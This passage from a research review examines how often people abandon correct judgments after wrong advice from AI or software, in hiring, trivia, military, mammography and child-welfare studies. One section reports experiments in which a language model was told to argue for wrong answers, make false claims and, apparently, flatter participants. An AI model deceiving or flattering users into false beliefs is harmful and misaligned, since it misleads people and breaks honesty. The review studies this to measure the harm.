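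*Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments in which 1,403 students and human resources employees judged whether each of 16 applicants was suitable to head quality management at a car company. Half of the applicants met the criteria. The advice was right for 75 percent of the resumes, and the researchers chose at random which ones received wrong advice. The control group's accuracy is therefore a fair estimate of how people would have done on those resumes without advice.

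The next table applies the same calculation to both papers. The last column shows the lowest harmful switch rate that fits the results.

| Experiment | Correct without advice | After correct advice | After wrong advice | Minimum harmful switch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux, algorithm | 64.2% | About 69% | 44.6% | 31% |
| Cecil and colleagues, students | 68.2% | 72.7% | 57.6% | 16% |
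| Cecil and colleagues, HR employees | 68.2% | 71.4% | 55.9% | 18% |
| Cecil and colleagues, heatmaps, 60 seconds | 70.6% | 78.4% | 61.1% | 13% |
| Cecil and colleagues, heatmaps, no time limit | 72.7% | 76.9% | 62.1% | 15% |
| Cecil and colleagues, bar charts | 72.0% | 76.9% | 63.0% | 13% |

(The figures for the second and third rows combine advice from a supposed AI and a supposed colleague, which had similar effects. The last three rows combine people who saw explanations with people who didn't.)

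In every row, wrong advice lowered accuracy by more than correct advice raised it. For the human resources employees, accuracy fell 12.3 points on the quarter of the resumes with wrong advice and rose 3.2 points on the rest. Averaged over all 16 resumes, that is a loss of 3.1 points and a gain of 2.4, so their overall accuracy hardly changed.

Assuming nobody switched away from the advice, these employees accepted about 10 percent of the corrections they needed and made harmful switches at 18 percent of opportunities. On that assumption, they followed wrong advice at least as readily as correct advice, even though they rated wrong advice lower in quality on average and were less confident in their decisions after seeing it. Participants in the first heatmap experiment did better, accepting roughly 26 percent of the corrections they needed and making harmful switches at roughly 13 percent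 of opportunities. Neither heatmaps of the important words nor bar charts for each criterion clearly affected how well people resisted wrong advice. The charts should have made some errors obvious, since an applicant could have a full green bar for every requirement and still get an "unsuitable" verdict.

Kupfer and colleagues (2023) studied how people check a system's work in *Check the box!*. They gave 93 participants, mostly students, a dashboard that rated ten applicants for each of two jobs, and asked them to pick the best five. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it didn't recognize an academic title. To find these errors, participants had to click through to the applicants' details.

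Participants who opened more of the detailed pages tended to pick more of the right applicants, with correlations of 0.49 for the first job and 0.34 for the second. Careful people may both check more and choose better, so this doesn't prove that checking improved the choices. A warning about possible errors led participants to open more of these pages on the first job, about 15 compared with 8, but it had no significant effect on the number of correct choices. Reminding participants that they were legally responsible for checking the assessment had no clear effect on how many pages they opened or how many correct choices they made.

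All the groups chose more than four of the five right applicants on average. If both overrated applicants reached the dashboard's top five, someone who copied its ranking would have scored only three, so most participants must have corrected at least some errors. However, participants made no choices before seeing the dashboard, and every group had it, so the experiment can't show whether the wrong ratings overturned correct choices, or even whether the dashboard helped or harmed overall.

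### A change in who gets chosen

Advice can change which groups get interviews without making the choices any less accurate. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) studied this in *No Thoughts Just AI* with 528 American participants, who chose three of five applicants to interview in each scenario. Two qualified applicants were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, as shown by their names and the organizations they belonged to. For these four, the researchers selected work histories that 40 online raters had scored as about equally good. The fifth applicant was unqualified and served as an attention check.

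Without AI, participants favored White applicants for high-status jobs in 49 percent of scenarios. This share rose to 90 percent when a simulated AI recommended only the White applicants and fell to 9 percent when it recommended only the non-White applicants. The recommendations often influenced even participants who considered them poor.

The 90 percent refers to scenarios, not interviews. A participant who chose three qualified applicants had to take two from one group and one from the other, so changing a single choice reversed which group was favored. White applicants' share of interviews rose from about 50 to 63 percent when the AI favored them and fell to 36 percent when it favored the others. Both shifts were still close to the largest the task allowed.

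None of these changes was a harmful switch, because the four qualified applicants were supposed to be equally good and so there was no correct answer to abandon. The recommendations would seriously harm the applicants who lost interviews because of their race, but an employer who monitored only the quality of new staff might never notice. The experiment also lacks first judgments in the usual sense, because participants started with a scenario without AI but didn't reconsider the same choice with advice.

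People don't always follow AI recommendations to select candidates from a particular group. *Applying XAI to an AI-based system for candidate management* reports a German experiment in which participants were less likely to select a "foreign-race" candidate if the AI had recommended that person. The researchers suggest that aversion to algorithms may be a reason. Participants who saw no recommendations already selected many of these candidates, so the system had little discrimination to correct.

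*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) examines real recruitment at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. It compares the gender balance of candidates chosen by recruiters, by a recommender system and by the two together. Recruiters can ignore the recommended candidates and search for their own, and these searches provide a comparison without AI. But recruiters may ignore the system mainly for certain kinds of jobs, and a different gender balance in those jobs could look like an effect of the AI.

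### What complete experiments would require

Errors are easier to establish in the forensic experiments than in the hiring experiments, because an examiner who declares a match between prints from two different people is certainly wrong. Dror and colleagues also studied professionals on thousands of lists in their normal work, and no hiring experiment here comes close to that. The face-matching experiments are weaker evidence about professionals because they relied on laypeople. According to research that Carragher and Hancock cite, passport officers as a group are no better than untrained people at matching unfamiliar faces. However, officers may use a familiar system differently than laypeople would.

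The hiring experiments are better at isolating the effect of wrong advice, at least on the answers the researchers defined as correct. Cecil and colleagues assigned the errors at random and had a control group judge the same resumes. Their results make it very likely that wrong advice overturned some correct judgments. It is much less certain how often this would happen with real applicants, because all the resumes were for one invented job and the software's errors followed no realistic pattern.

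A full before-and-after study of fingerprint searches could start with candidate lists from the software that examiners normally use. Examiners would first see the candidates in random order, without ranks or scores, and record a conclusion on each. They would then see the ranking and could revise their conclusions. A control group would review the same candidates twice without seeing the ranking. The researchers would need to count changes to "inconclusive" separately. When an examiner moves from a correct match to "inconclusive", the investigation loses a correct identification even though the examiner hasn't made a false exclusion. Face-matching experiments would need a simpler change, with participants judging each pair before the computer's answer appears.

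In a hiring experiment, participants would submit a shortlist, see the AI's ranking and then submit a second shortlist. Replacing a suitable applicant with an unsuitable one on the AI's advice would count as a harmful switch. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) used this order in a workplace experiment with images. Recruiters may not mind the order. Langer (2020), in *Changing the Means of Managerial Work*, found that people were more satisfied with their selection when they saw an automated ranking after reviewing the applicants than when they saw it before. To count harmful switches, though, researchers would also need people to record a choice before seeing the ranking.

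*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, similarly calls for blind baselines and a comparison with people working alone. It also recommends checking whether reviewers defer to the system more for some groups of applicants. To link this deference to accuracy, researchers could vary race and qualifications independently and plant errors that favor weaker applicants from one group. They could then count the correct choices that people abandoned and identify which applicants were harmed as a result.

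The hardest part would still be establishing which hiring judgments were correct. *Better Together* (2025) reports two recruitment field experiments in which hiring managers interviewed candidates without seeing the AI's reports or knowing which recruiters had seen them, so the managers' opinions could serve as a separate standard. Job performance is another possible standard, and researchers have used it in field data on managers who overrule hiring tests. Both leave out the applicants whom recruiters reject. If a recruiter drops a strong applicant because of wrong advice, no manager meets that person and the harmful switch goes unrecorded. An employer could find such cases only by interviewing everyone on either shortlist, including the applicants the recruiter dropped.

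## Experiments with language-model advice outside the professions

In several recent experiments, students, trivia players and military cadets gave a first judgment before seeing any advice, so we can count or estimate their harmful switches. Much of the advice came from language models. A language model can give reasons for its answer and reply to objections, unlike a label on a photograph or a score on a resume. Its explanations might expose a mistake or make it more convincing.

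### An assistant that argues for the wrong answer

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) report four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered those again. In the first three experiments the advisor was GPT-4.5, an older language model, instructed to argue for an assigned answer and to make false claims if necessary. It always disagreed with the participant on the last of the five questions.

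In the third experiment, which had 420 students, the last question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95 percent on average. The assistant argued for the wrong answer, so every student had one harm opportunity, and the share who switched is the harmful switch rate. Some students had a conversation with the assistant, while others saw only a one-line message stating the supposedly correct answer. Only some students learned the true answer after each question.

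| Type of advice | Assistant right on the first four questions | Assistant wrong on the first four questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line message, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line message, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

A record of earlier errors protected students only if someone told them about the errors. Without feedback, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row was at least as persuasive as one that had been right four times. (The difference between 48 and 38 percent could easily be chance, since each group had only 39 to 61 students.)

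The table suggests that people can gain trust in language models as well as lose it, although Jones and colleagues conclude that trust starts high and is lost rather than gained. Feedback raised the harmful switch rate in conversations from 38 to 67 percent when the assistant had been right, and lowered it by about as much when the assistant had been wrong. An assistant whose good record users have been able to confirm may therefore do the most damage when it makes a rare error.

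No control group answered the questions twice without advice. Jones and colleagues instead used the students' confidence ratings to estimate that about 3 percent would have switched by chance. Those ratings were not very reliable, because across the experiments 45 percent of answers given with at least 90 percent confidence were wrong. But only 6 percent of students switched after a one-line message from an assistant they knew to be unreliable, so unprompted changes were probably rare.

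The first experiment instead used questions that each of 123 students had been least sure about. The assistant was right half of the time, and all the students received feedback. They abandoned 82 percent of their correct answers after wrong advice and 76 percent of their wrong answers after correct advice. Accuracy fell from 51 to 47 percent, as we would expect if people can't tell good advice from bad. Even after four confirmed errors, students adopted the assistant's answer 61 percent of the time, although they rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7.

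These rates are for an advisor that was trying to persuade. A model that errs by accident might argue less skillfully, or it might admit the mistake when challenged. The persuaders admitted the mistake, despite their instructions, in 8 percent of the conversations in which they had to defend a false answer.

### Expert trivia teams

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied 23 experienced trivia players in nine teams over 24 matches. On bonus questions, each team agreed on a guess, then saw answers from two AI systems, with confidence scores and explanations, before giving a final answer. The systems came from an open competition and were 30 to 80 percent accurate. Over 1,440 decisions, the teams' accuracy rose from 42.8 percent for initial guesses to 81.7 percent for final answers. Always picking the better of the two AI answers would have scored 77.6 percent, so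 the teams did better than complementary performance requires.

Gor and colleagues report that teams gave up a correct guess for a wrong suggestion 1.7 percent of the time and failed to adopt a correct suggestion 3.9 percent of the time. They conclude that the teams' main fault was relying on AI too little. But the denominators for these rates, 666 and 998, add up to 1,664. A guess can't be both right and wrong, so the two groups should not overlap, and their total should not exceed 1,440.

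The two percentages aren't comparable anyway. In 604 of the 666 cases, at least one AI had given the same correct answer as the team, so there was little pressure to switch. In the other 62, no AI agreed with the correct team, and teams made harmful switches in eight (12.9 percent). In the equivalent cases where the team was wrong, with no AI repeating its guess and at least one giving the right answer, teams kept the wrong guess 2 percent of the time. So when the AIs all disagreed with them, teams were more likely to give up a right answer than to keep a wrong one. Eight switches is a small number, and the problem with the totals makes all of these rates uncertain.

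Many of the missed opportunities were also easy to take. In 820 of the 998 cases, the team was unsure of its guess or had none, so it could have adopted an AI's answer without giving up a guess it was confident in. When teams were confident and no AI supported them, they kept 8.3 percent of their wrong guesses and abandoned 8.9 percent of their right ones, so they showed no bias toward keeping or abandoning their guesses.

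Teams had much more trouble correcting a wrong guess when one AI repeated it and the other gave the right answer. They kept the wrong guess in 20 of these 31 cases (64.5 percent), and those 20 made up about half of the 39 missed corrections. The AI that agreed with them gave them a reason to ignore the correction, even though a second AI is supposed to catch the first one's errors.

Teams were also more likely to switch when the two AIs agreed. They changed their answer 82 percent of the time when both AIs gave the same correct answer, and 45 percent when the AIs disagreed. Gor and colleagues write that harmful switches exceeded 10 percent when both AIs agreed on a wrong answer, but this contradicts their detailed counts, in which all 11 harmful switches happened when the AIs disagreed.

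### Military cadets and the public

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) also argue that people reject good advice more often than they accept bad advice. They compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 university-educated members of the public, aged 25 or under, from nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. They then saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could revise their answer. The advice was a single line rather than a conversation, and it was wrong about half the time.

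On the easier images, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of all trials with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong, and the public did so in 9.0 percent. On trials with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 percent after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. The harmful switch rates must be higher, because these figures include trials where participants had made the same mistake as the AI and had no correct answer to abandon. In the practice rounds, cadets were right 77 percent of the time and the public 52 percent. If both groups were as accurate in the main task as in practice, their harmful switch rates were about 11 and 35 percent.

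A score of 52 percent on a two-way choice is barely better than guessing. Many of the public's harmful switches may therefore have replaced lucky guesses, and people had some reason to follow an advisor that had supposedly "undergone extensive testing". The cadets' advantage remained after the adjustment for practice scores, so skill may not explain all of it. Kahn and colleagues suggest that training helped, but they surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and the two groups differed in many other ways.

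The rates for rejecting correct advice were 44.4 percent for cadets and 45.1 percent for the public, again as shares of all trials with AI advice. Since only about half of the advice was correct, this would mean that participants rejected roughly nine out of ten correct recommendations. The counts almost certainly include trials in which people had already given the right answer and kept it. Using the practice scores again to remove these trials leaves about 300 real missed corrections among the public's 718 "rejections" and about 30 among the cadets' 229. That is still more than the 143 harmful switches by the public and 20 by the cadets, but the gap is much smaller than in the published figures, and it would shrink further if participants improved after practice.

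### Measuring harm without a first judgment

Other researchers have reported large losses in accuracy without asking what people thought before the advice. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose questions that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong. When people were not paid for accuracy, those without AI were right 27.5 percent of the time and those with AI 9.2 percent. One of the five experiments measured confidence, which averaged 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

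Because of the wrong advice, people lost at least two-thirds of the correct answers they would otherwise have given. This isn't quite a harmful switch rate, since many participants may have asked the AI before thinking of any answer. Some people in the group without AI may also have looked the films up online, but the researchers didn't record this. We can't infer much about language models in general from the size of the loss, because stronger models such as GPT-5.5 often answered most of these questions correctly.

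Participants could also decline to answer. In the first experiment, they did so on 36 percent of questions without AI and on 6 percent when they could consult it. Someone who would have said "I don't know" but instead gives the AI's wrong answer has not made a harmful switch, because they had no correct judgment to lose. But they now believe something false, often with confidence, and a count of harmful switches would not include this error.

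In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, so that it overrides both intuition and deliberate thought. Their three experiments at the Wharton School had 1,372 participants and used a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles that tend to prompt a quick but wrong answer. According to Marcoccia and colleagues, Shaw and Nave secretly varied the AI's accuracy, and people who consulted it when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident.

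A fall in accuracy is good evidence of harm but weaker evidence of surrender. Some participants may have worked out an answer, compared it with the AI's and decided the AI was more likely to be right, while others may never have tried the puzzle.

A very easy task can partly make up for not recording people's judgments before they see advice. In *Turning Off Your Better Judgment*, Liel and Zalmanson (2025) gave 1,445 online workers simple image-classification tasks that people could do perfectly without help. If almost everyone would have answered correctly alone, nearly every wrong answer after wrong advice replaced a correct judgment. *Turning Off Your Better Judgement*, an earlier paper by Liel and Zalmanson on this research, reports that workers followed clearly wrong recommendations on 8.8 to 26.5 percent of tasks.

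### Conversation and explanations

In the experiment with confident students, conversations overturned 42 percent of correct answers, while one-line messages overturned 17 percent. Part of this difference may come from the instructions, which described the one-line message as a hint from "an experimental AI assistant" but called the conversation partner "an advisor". The second label may have sounded more dependable.

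Conversation also helped students who were wrong. The next table covers students who received no feedback. It uses their answers to the first four questions, which included disagreements of both kinds.

| Type of advice | Switched to a wrong answer | Switched to a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| One-line message | 32% | 25% |
| Conversation | 48% | 81% |

If the assistant were right in half of all disagreements, one-line messages would lower accuracy on those questions by about 3 or 4 percentage points, while conversations would raise it by about 16. Counting only harmful switches would make conversation look purely harmful. However, the correct and incorrect arguments came from different assistants, one always right and one always wrong, and on the first question students were almost as easy to persuade of a false answer (59 percent) as of a true one (65 percent).

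Longer conversations were no more persuasive than shorter ones. The odds that participants gave way were about 2.5 times as high when the model's opening message flattered them, even after Jones and colleagues accounted for how much the participant's first message had resisted. The model's flattery wasn't randomly assigned, so this doesn't prove that it caused the switches. People who enjoy effortful thinking resisted somewhat better. Higher self-rated expertise in a subject was not associated with better resistance, though only 3 percent of the ratings were "advanced".

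Among the trivia players, explanations that cited specific clues from the question increased switching away from wrong answers by 12 percent. This is consistent with Fok and Weld's theory, because such clues let players check the reasoning. But players also favored explanations that contained quotation marks or repeated words from the question, and these features were weak evidence that the answer was right. Earlier experiments with hotel reviews and resumes found no clear sign that highlighting important words prevented harmful switches.

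In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) had 160 people classify buildings by architectural style. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's answers, and others saw the answers with either correct or incorrect explanations. Incorrect explanations for correct answers made people perform worse, both while they had the AI and later, when they worked without it. This effect doesn't count as harmful switching, which requires wrong advice, but it lends some support to Wies and colleagues' explanation for why clinicians in the melanoma study dropped correct diagnoses even though the AI agreed with them.

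Spitzer and colleagues also describe a bird-identification experiment by Morrison and colleagues (2024), in which incorrect explanations misled people who knew little about birds. A novice cannot easily tell when an explanation describes the wrong wing pattern.

### Confidence

People who are sure of a correct answer are harder to mislead. Combining their four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that a language model arguing for a false answer would persuade 82 percent of people who were 50 percent confident in the right one and 60 percent of those who were 90 percent confident. For people who started out wrong, the same increase in confidence reduced switching only from 83 to 77 percent. So confident people were better at telling good arguments from bad, perhaps because they knew more about the subject. This pattern held for conversations but not for one-line messages.

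The AI's stated confidence is a poorer guide, at least when people have to compare two systems. When trivia teams revised their answers based on the AIs' confidence scores, they were right only about half of the time. A score of 93 percent from one system did not mean the same as 93 percent from another. The cadets responded sensibly to descriptions of the advisor's testing, switching in 8.5 percent of cases when it was described as extensively tested and 4.6 percent when testing was still under way. The public switched about equally often in both cases. But the description was unrelated to whether the advice was correct, so the experiment can't show whether paying attention to it prevents harm.

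### Social pressure

Liel and Zalmanson suspected that some people follow an algorithm for the same reason they go along with a group. Workers who felt more uncomfortable about disagreeing with the AI were more likely to accept its obvious mistakes, and this discomfort statistically explained part of the effect. Or the workers may have assumed that disagreeing would get their work rejected. Either way, telling people that the AI is often wrong may not be enough if they already know the right answer and are reluctant to give it.

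Several AIs could add to the pressure. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) cites research on group decisions in which combined advice pushed people to conform. The trivia results only partly fit this. Teams switched more readily when both AIs agreed, but they were usually right to do so, and they resisted a correction if even one AI shared their mistake.

### Incentives

Paying people for accuracy reduced the harm in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments. In three of them, some participants earned ten cents for each correct answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The last column of the table shows the smallest share of correct answers that people could have lost because of the AI's wrong advice.

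| Advice and payment | Correct without AI | Correct with AI | Minimum loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| On request, unpaid | 28% | 10% | 64% |
| On request, paid | 33% | 17% | 48% |
| On request, unpaid (second experiment) | 28% | 11% | 61% |
| On request, paid, with reminders | 27% | 16% | 41% |
| Shown automatically, unpaid | 27% | 7% | 74% |
| Shown automatically, paid | 27% | 14% | 48% |

Payment also helped when the advice appeared automatically, so it can't have worked only by discouraging people from asking for advice. Some participants must have become more willing to override the advice. Even so, those who could earn money lost at least two-fifths of their correct answers.

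These results are compatible with Shaw and Nave's finding that incentives did not eliminate the effect of a faulty AI, since the ten-cent incentive didn't eliminate it either. Liel and Zalmanson's workers also followed fewer wrong recommendations when they believed their decisions had a large effect on real life. Jones and colleagues paid nothing for correct answers, so their switch rates may be higher than if mistakes had consequences.

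### Why the results differ

The experiments' results differ most on how well people distinguish good advice from bad. The next table compares disagreements between people and AI in three of the experiments. For the trivia teams, it includes only cases in which no AI supported the team's guess.

| Participants and advisor | Gave up a correct answer after wrong advice | Gave up a wrong answer after correct advice |
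|---|---|---|
| Unsure students, language model | 82% | 76% |
| Confident online participants, language model | 63% | 78% |
| Confident online participants, another participant | 33% | 65% |
| Expert trivia teams, two AI systems | 13% | 98% |

(The trivia teams didn't always replace a wrong guess with the right answer, because the two AIs sometimes disagreed.)

The middle rows come from Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, which compared GPT-5 with human advisors given the same instructions to persuade. Half of the participants were right at first, so the figures imply that accuracy rose by about 8 points with the language model and 16 points with a person. The human advisors may have been more useful even though they were less persuasive, because people often saw through their false arguments. This result is tentative, because the advantage of arguing for true claims rather than false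 ones did not differ significantly between the model and the human advisors.

Confidence doesn't explain why the trivia teams did so much better, because even confident teams gave up over 90 percent of their wrong guesses and only 9 percent of their right ones. Deliberate deception can't be the whole explanation either, because students who saw one-line messages with no misleading argument were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

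The task seems a more likely cause. A trivia player who can't recall a name will often recognize it on seeing it, and can check it against the clues. The correct answers to the students' questions felt wrong to many people, so seeing them brought no such recognition. The trivia players also had years of practice and could talk to their teammates. To separate these influences, researchers would need to give the same questions to experts and novices, both alone and in teams.

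The AI's accuracy has a less direct effect. It determines how many harm opportunities people face, but it affected how students responded to wrong advice only when they learned which answers had been right. The trivia teams got better over several rounds at choosing between conflicting AI answers, although the researchers didn't tell them how accurate the systems were. The teams had the kind of feedback that half of the students lacked, because in the other part of the game the AI answered aloud and players heard whether it was right.

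## Evidence from systems in use

The trivia players learned which of the AI's answers were right, but people who use AI at work often don't. A radiologist who clears a mammogram because the software found nothing may not find out for years, or ever, that the woman had cancer. Her hospital won't know that the software changed her mind either, because such systems typically show the advice from the start and save only the final decision.

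Even if systems saved people's first judgments, those judgments would be hard to score, because institutions tend to learn the right answer only after someone acts. In breast screening, women recalled for more tests soon get a diagnosis, so if advice leads a radiologist to order a needless recall, the mistake comes to light quickly. But if advice leads her to drop a recall that would have revealed a cancer, the mistake may stay hidden until the tumor causes symptoms or the woman returns for her next screening.

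Breast screening provides some of the best field evidence. Screening programs follow large numbers of women over time, and in a few studies radiologists committed to a reading before they saw the software's advice.

### A trial that measured the net result

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report a large randomized trial in Sweden. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as usual. In the other group, radiologists had AI support, and the AI's risk score also determined whether one or two of them read each mammogram. According to Diagnostic Imaging (2026), radiologists detected 80.5 percent of cancers with AI support and 73.8 percent without it. In both groups, they correctly cleared 98.5 percent of the women who didn't have cancer.

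The gain of 6.7 points is a net result. In every 100 cancers, as many as 19.5 detections could have been lost and 26.2 gained. Similarly, the AI could have led radiologists to recall some women needlessly while sparing others a needless recall, leaving the rates of false alarms equal. The trial also changed the number of readers, so even the net result doesn't measure the effect of the advice alone.

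The detection percentages also depend on how researchers estimate the total number of cancers. They add the cancers found at screening to interval cancers, which are found between screenings. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports that the trial included 105,934 women, with 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 in the AI group and 1.76 in the group without AI, a difference that could be due to chance. Together with the detection percentages, these rates imply that radiologists found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it.

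There were 1.4 more detections per 1,000 women but only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other tumors would probably have been found at a later screening, but some might never have caused symptoms. Finding a harmless cancer counts as a success in these statistics, although it can lead to needless treatment.

### Alerts that follow a normal reading

The German study PRAIM comes much closer to counting switches. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. Two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either found it suspicious, they met with a senior colleague to decide whether to recall the woman.

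For 260,739 of the women, at least one radiologist used a program with a "safety net". The program gave no alert until the radiologist had read the mammogram. If the radiologist called it normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, an alert appeared with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist could accept or reject it. This creates a before-and-after comparison in everyday work, but only for mammograms that the radiologist first judged normal.

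| What happened after the alert | Examinations |
|---|---|
| Radiologist rejected it | 1,156 |
| Radiologist accepted it, but the conference did not recall the woman | 536 |
| Recall, no cancer found | 337 |
| Recall, cancer found | 204 |
| All alerts shown | 2,233 |

The 204 recalls that found cancer are beneficial switches. The 337 that did not are harmful ones by the definition used here, though it is reasonable for a radiologist to want a second look at a suspicious area. Recalls that followed an alert were more likely to find cancer, with about 1.7 needless recalls per cancer, compared with 5.9 across all the women in the AI group.

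We can also estimate a harmful switch rate for the radiologists alone. If every woman without a diagnosis was healthy, the alerts created 2,029 harm opportunities, and radiologists accepted the false alarm in 873 of them, or 43 percent. The conference then prevented recalls in 536 of those 873 cases. Few of the laboratory experiments had such a safeguard, so a high switch rate at one step of a real process may do less damage than the same rate in an experiment.

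The beneficial switch rate is much less certain because nobody knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct. If none were, radiologists accepted every correct alert. If 100 of the women with rejected alerts had cancer, radiologists accepted only 67 percent of correct alerts, while the harmful switch rate rises only slightly, to 45 percent. Eisemann and colleagues plan to find out by following the women for two to three years.

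They write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. That claim may be a little too strong, since the second radiologist could have flagged some of the same mammograms. But after adjusting for differences between the groups, they also found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, a difference of 1.0. The 204 cancers amount to 0.8 per 1,000, so most of them could well have been missed without AI. The adjustment matters because radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the AI program. Some used it for the easy cases and changed to other software for the rest.

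The records do not show switches from a suspicious reading to a normal one. The AI also tagged 59 percent of the mammograms in its group as "normal", and radiologists could see these tags before they started reading. If a tag persuaded a radiologist to ignore a suspicious spot, the records contain only a normal reading.

The comparison group gives some indication of the tags' effect, because the AI also classified those women's mammograms but the software used to read them didn't show the result. Radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 "normal" mammograms in the comparison group and 20 among 154,891 in the AI group. At the comparison group's rate, they would have found about 36 in the AI group, so the tags may have led them to miss as many as 16 cancers. However, radiologists in the AI group recalled a slightly larger share of women with "normal" mammograms (1.2 percent against 1.1),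 which is hard to explain if the tags made them complacent. These are raw counts from groups that radiologists partly selected themselves, and the difference in cancers is close to what chance could produce. At most, they suggest that any cancers missed because of the tags were few compared with the 204 found after alerts.

### Older software and one-way switches

Radiologists had worked in a similar order for years with computer-aided detection (CAD), older software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms. *Screening mammograms* (Morton, Whaley and colleagues, 2006) covers 21,349 mammograms that radiologists interpreted first without the marks and then with them. Before seeing the marks, they recalled 2,101 women, 105 of whom had cancer. After seeing them, they recalled another 199 women and found eight more cancers.

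*Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, a review of screening technology, describes a similar study by Freer and Ulissey of 12,860 women. Radiologists rejected 97.4 percent of the software's marks, but their recall rate still rose from 6.5 to 7.7 percent, or about 150 additional recalls. They found 41 of the 49 cancers themselves and the other eight with the software's help.

| Study | Recalls added | Cancers added | Needless recalls per added cancer |
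|---|---|---|---|
| Freer and Ulissey | About 150 | 8 | About 18 |
| Morton and colleagues | 199 | 8 | 24 |
| Eisemann and colleagues | 541 | 204 | 1.7 |

The newer system has a far better ratio, partly because it raised an alert for only the most suspicious 1.5 percent of mammograms. The radiologists in the study by Morton and colleagues also recalled women much more readily than the German ones did, even before they saw the marks.

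All the switches in the table go from "normal" to "recall". Morton and colleagues' final total of 2,300 recalls is the original 2,101 plus the 199 new ones, so it seems that no radiologist withdrew a recall after the software failed to mark anything. The rules for using CAD discouraged withdrawing recalls for that reason. According to *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, the US Food and Drug Administration requires radiologists to interpret a digital mammogram before they see the marks, and they must not dismiss a finding because the software missed it. iCAD (2023), which makes such software, instructs radiologists that the presence or absence of a mark should not influence their diagnosis or decisions about further tests.

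If radiologists follow this rule, the software can cause needless recalls but can't lead them to drop a correct one. It also can't prevent the needless recalls that radiologists would have ordered anyway, which made up the great majority. If some radiologists break the rule without saying so, the studies may not show it.

AuntMinnie's *Breast CAD put to the test in high-volume community practice* describes nine San Francisco radiologists who read 105,336 mammograms in routine practice and decided whether to recall each woman before consulting computer-aided detection (CAD) software. When they recalled someone, they recorded whether the reason was their own finding, the software's or both. A radiologist who planned a recall and then dropped it after consulting the software had no recall to explain, so the database would not have included the change.

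The radiologists credited nine of the 341 cancers they found to the software alone. Yet they found 3.2 cancers per 1,000 mammograms, the same as in the years before they used the software. Unrecorded cases in which the software led them to miss a cancer could have offset the nine gains. Ordinary variation could also have hidden the gains, because nine cancers in 105,336 mammograms would raise the rate by less than 0.1 per 1,000. The share of women recalled rose from 5.8 to 6.5 percent.

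Levman (2013), in *Test Sensitivity in the Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer*, argues that studies with two readings of the same mammogram are more trustworthy than those that compare separate groups of women. In his example, a center finds 800 cancers a year and another 200 are discovered after a normal mammogram, so the detection rate is 80 percent. Computer-aided detection (CAD) then finds another 100 that would otherwise have waited until the next screening. The measured rate rises only to 900 out of 1,100, or 81.8 percent. But the center was also missing those 100 cancers before it had CAD. Counting them lowers the earlier rate to 800 out of 1,100, or 72.7 percent, so the real improvement is 9.1 points instead of 1.8.

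Levman concludes that two large studies probably underestimated the benefits of CAD for this reason. He is right that paired readings record the software's additional finds more reliably, but they are less reliable for losses, since a study that records only added recalls can't detect a cancer that a radiologist first identified and then dismissed. Radiologists who know that the software will check their work may also read less carefully the first time. Their first judgments would then be worse than without the software, and some of the apparent gains would only make up for this.

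### Miscalculated scores on a child-welfare hotline

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, produced wrong advice about real children, which researchers could not ethically have arranged. Staff on the county's hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20, which a statistical model calculates from public records. A supervisor must approve any decision not to investigate the cases with the highest predicted risk of a child's removal from home. For some time, database errors set some of the model's inputs to zero, and the staff saw incorrect scores.

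De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what the staff had seen and done. Staff paid attention to the tool. They investigated 58 percent of the cases in the highest-risk category before its introduction and 71 percent afterwards. But they often departed from scores that were wrong. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent if the score was too low and about 30 percent otherwise. They investigated 57 percent of the cases that the program wrongly placed in the highest-risk category, compared with 66 percent of all cases that it placed there.

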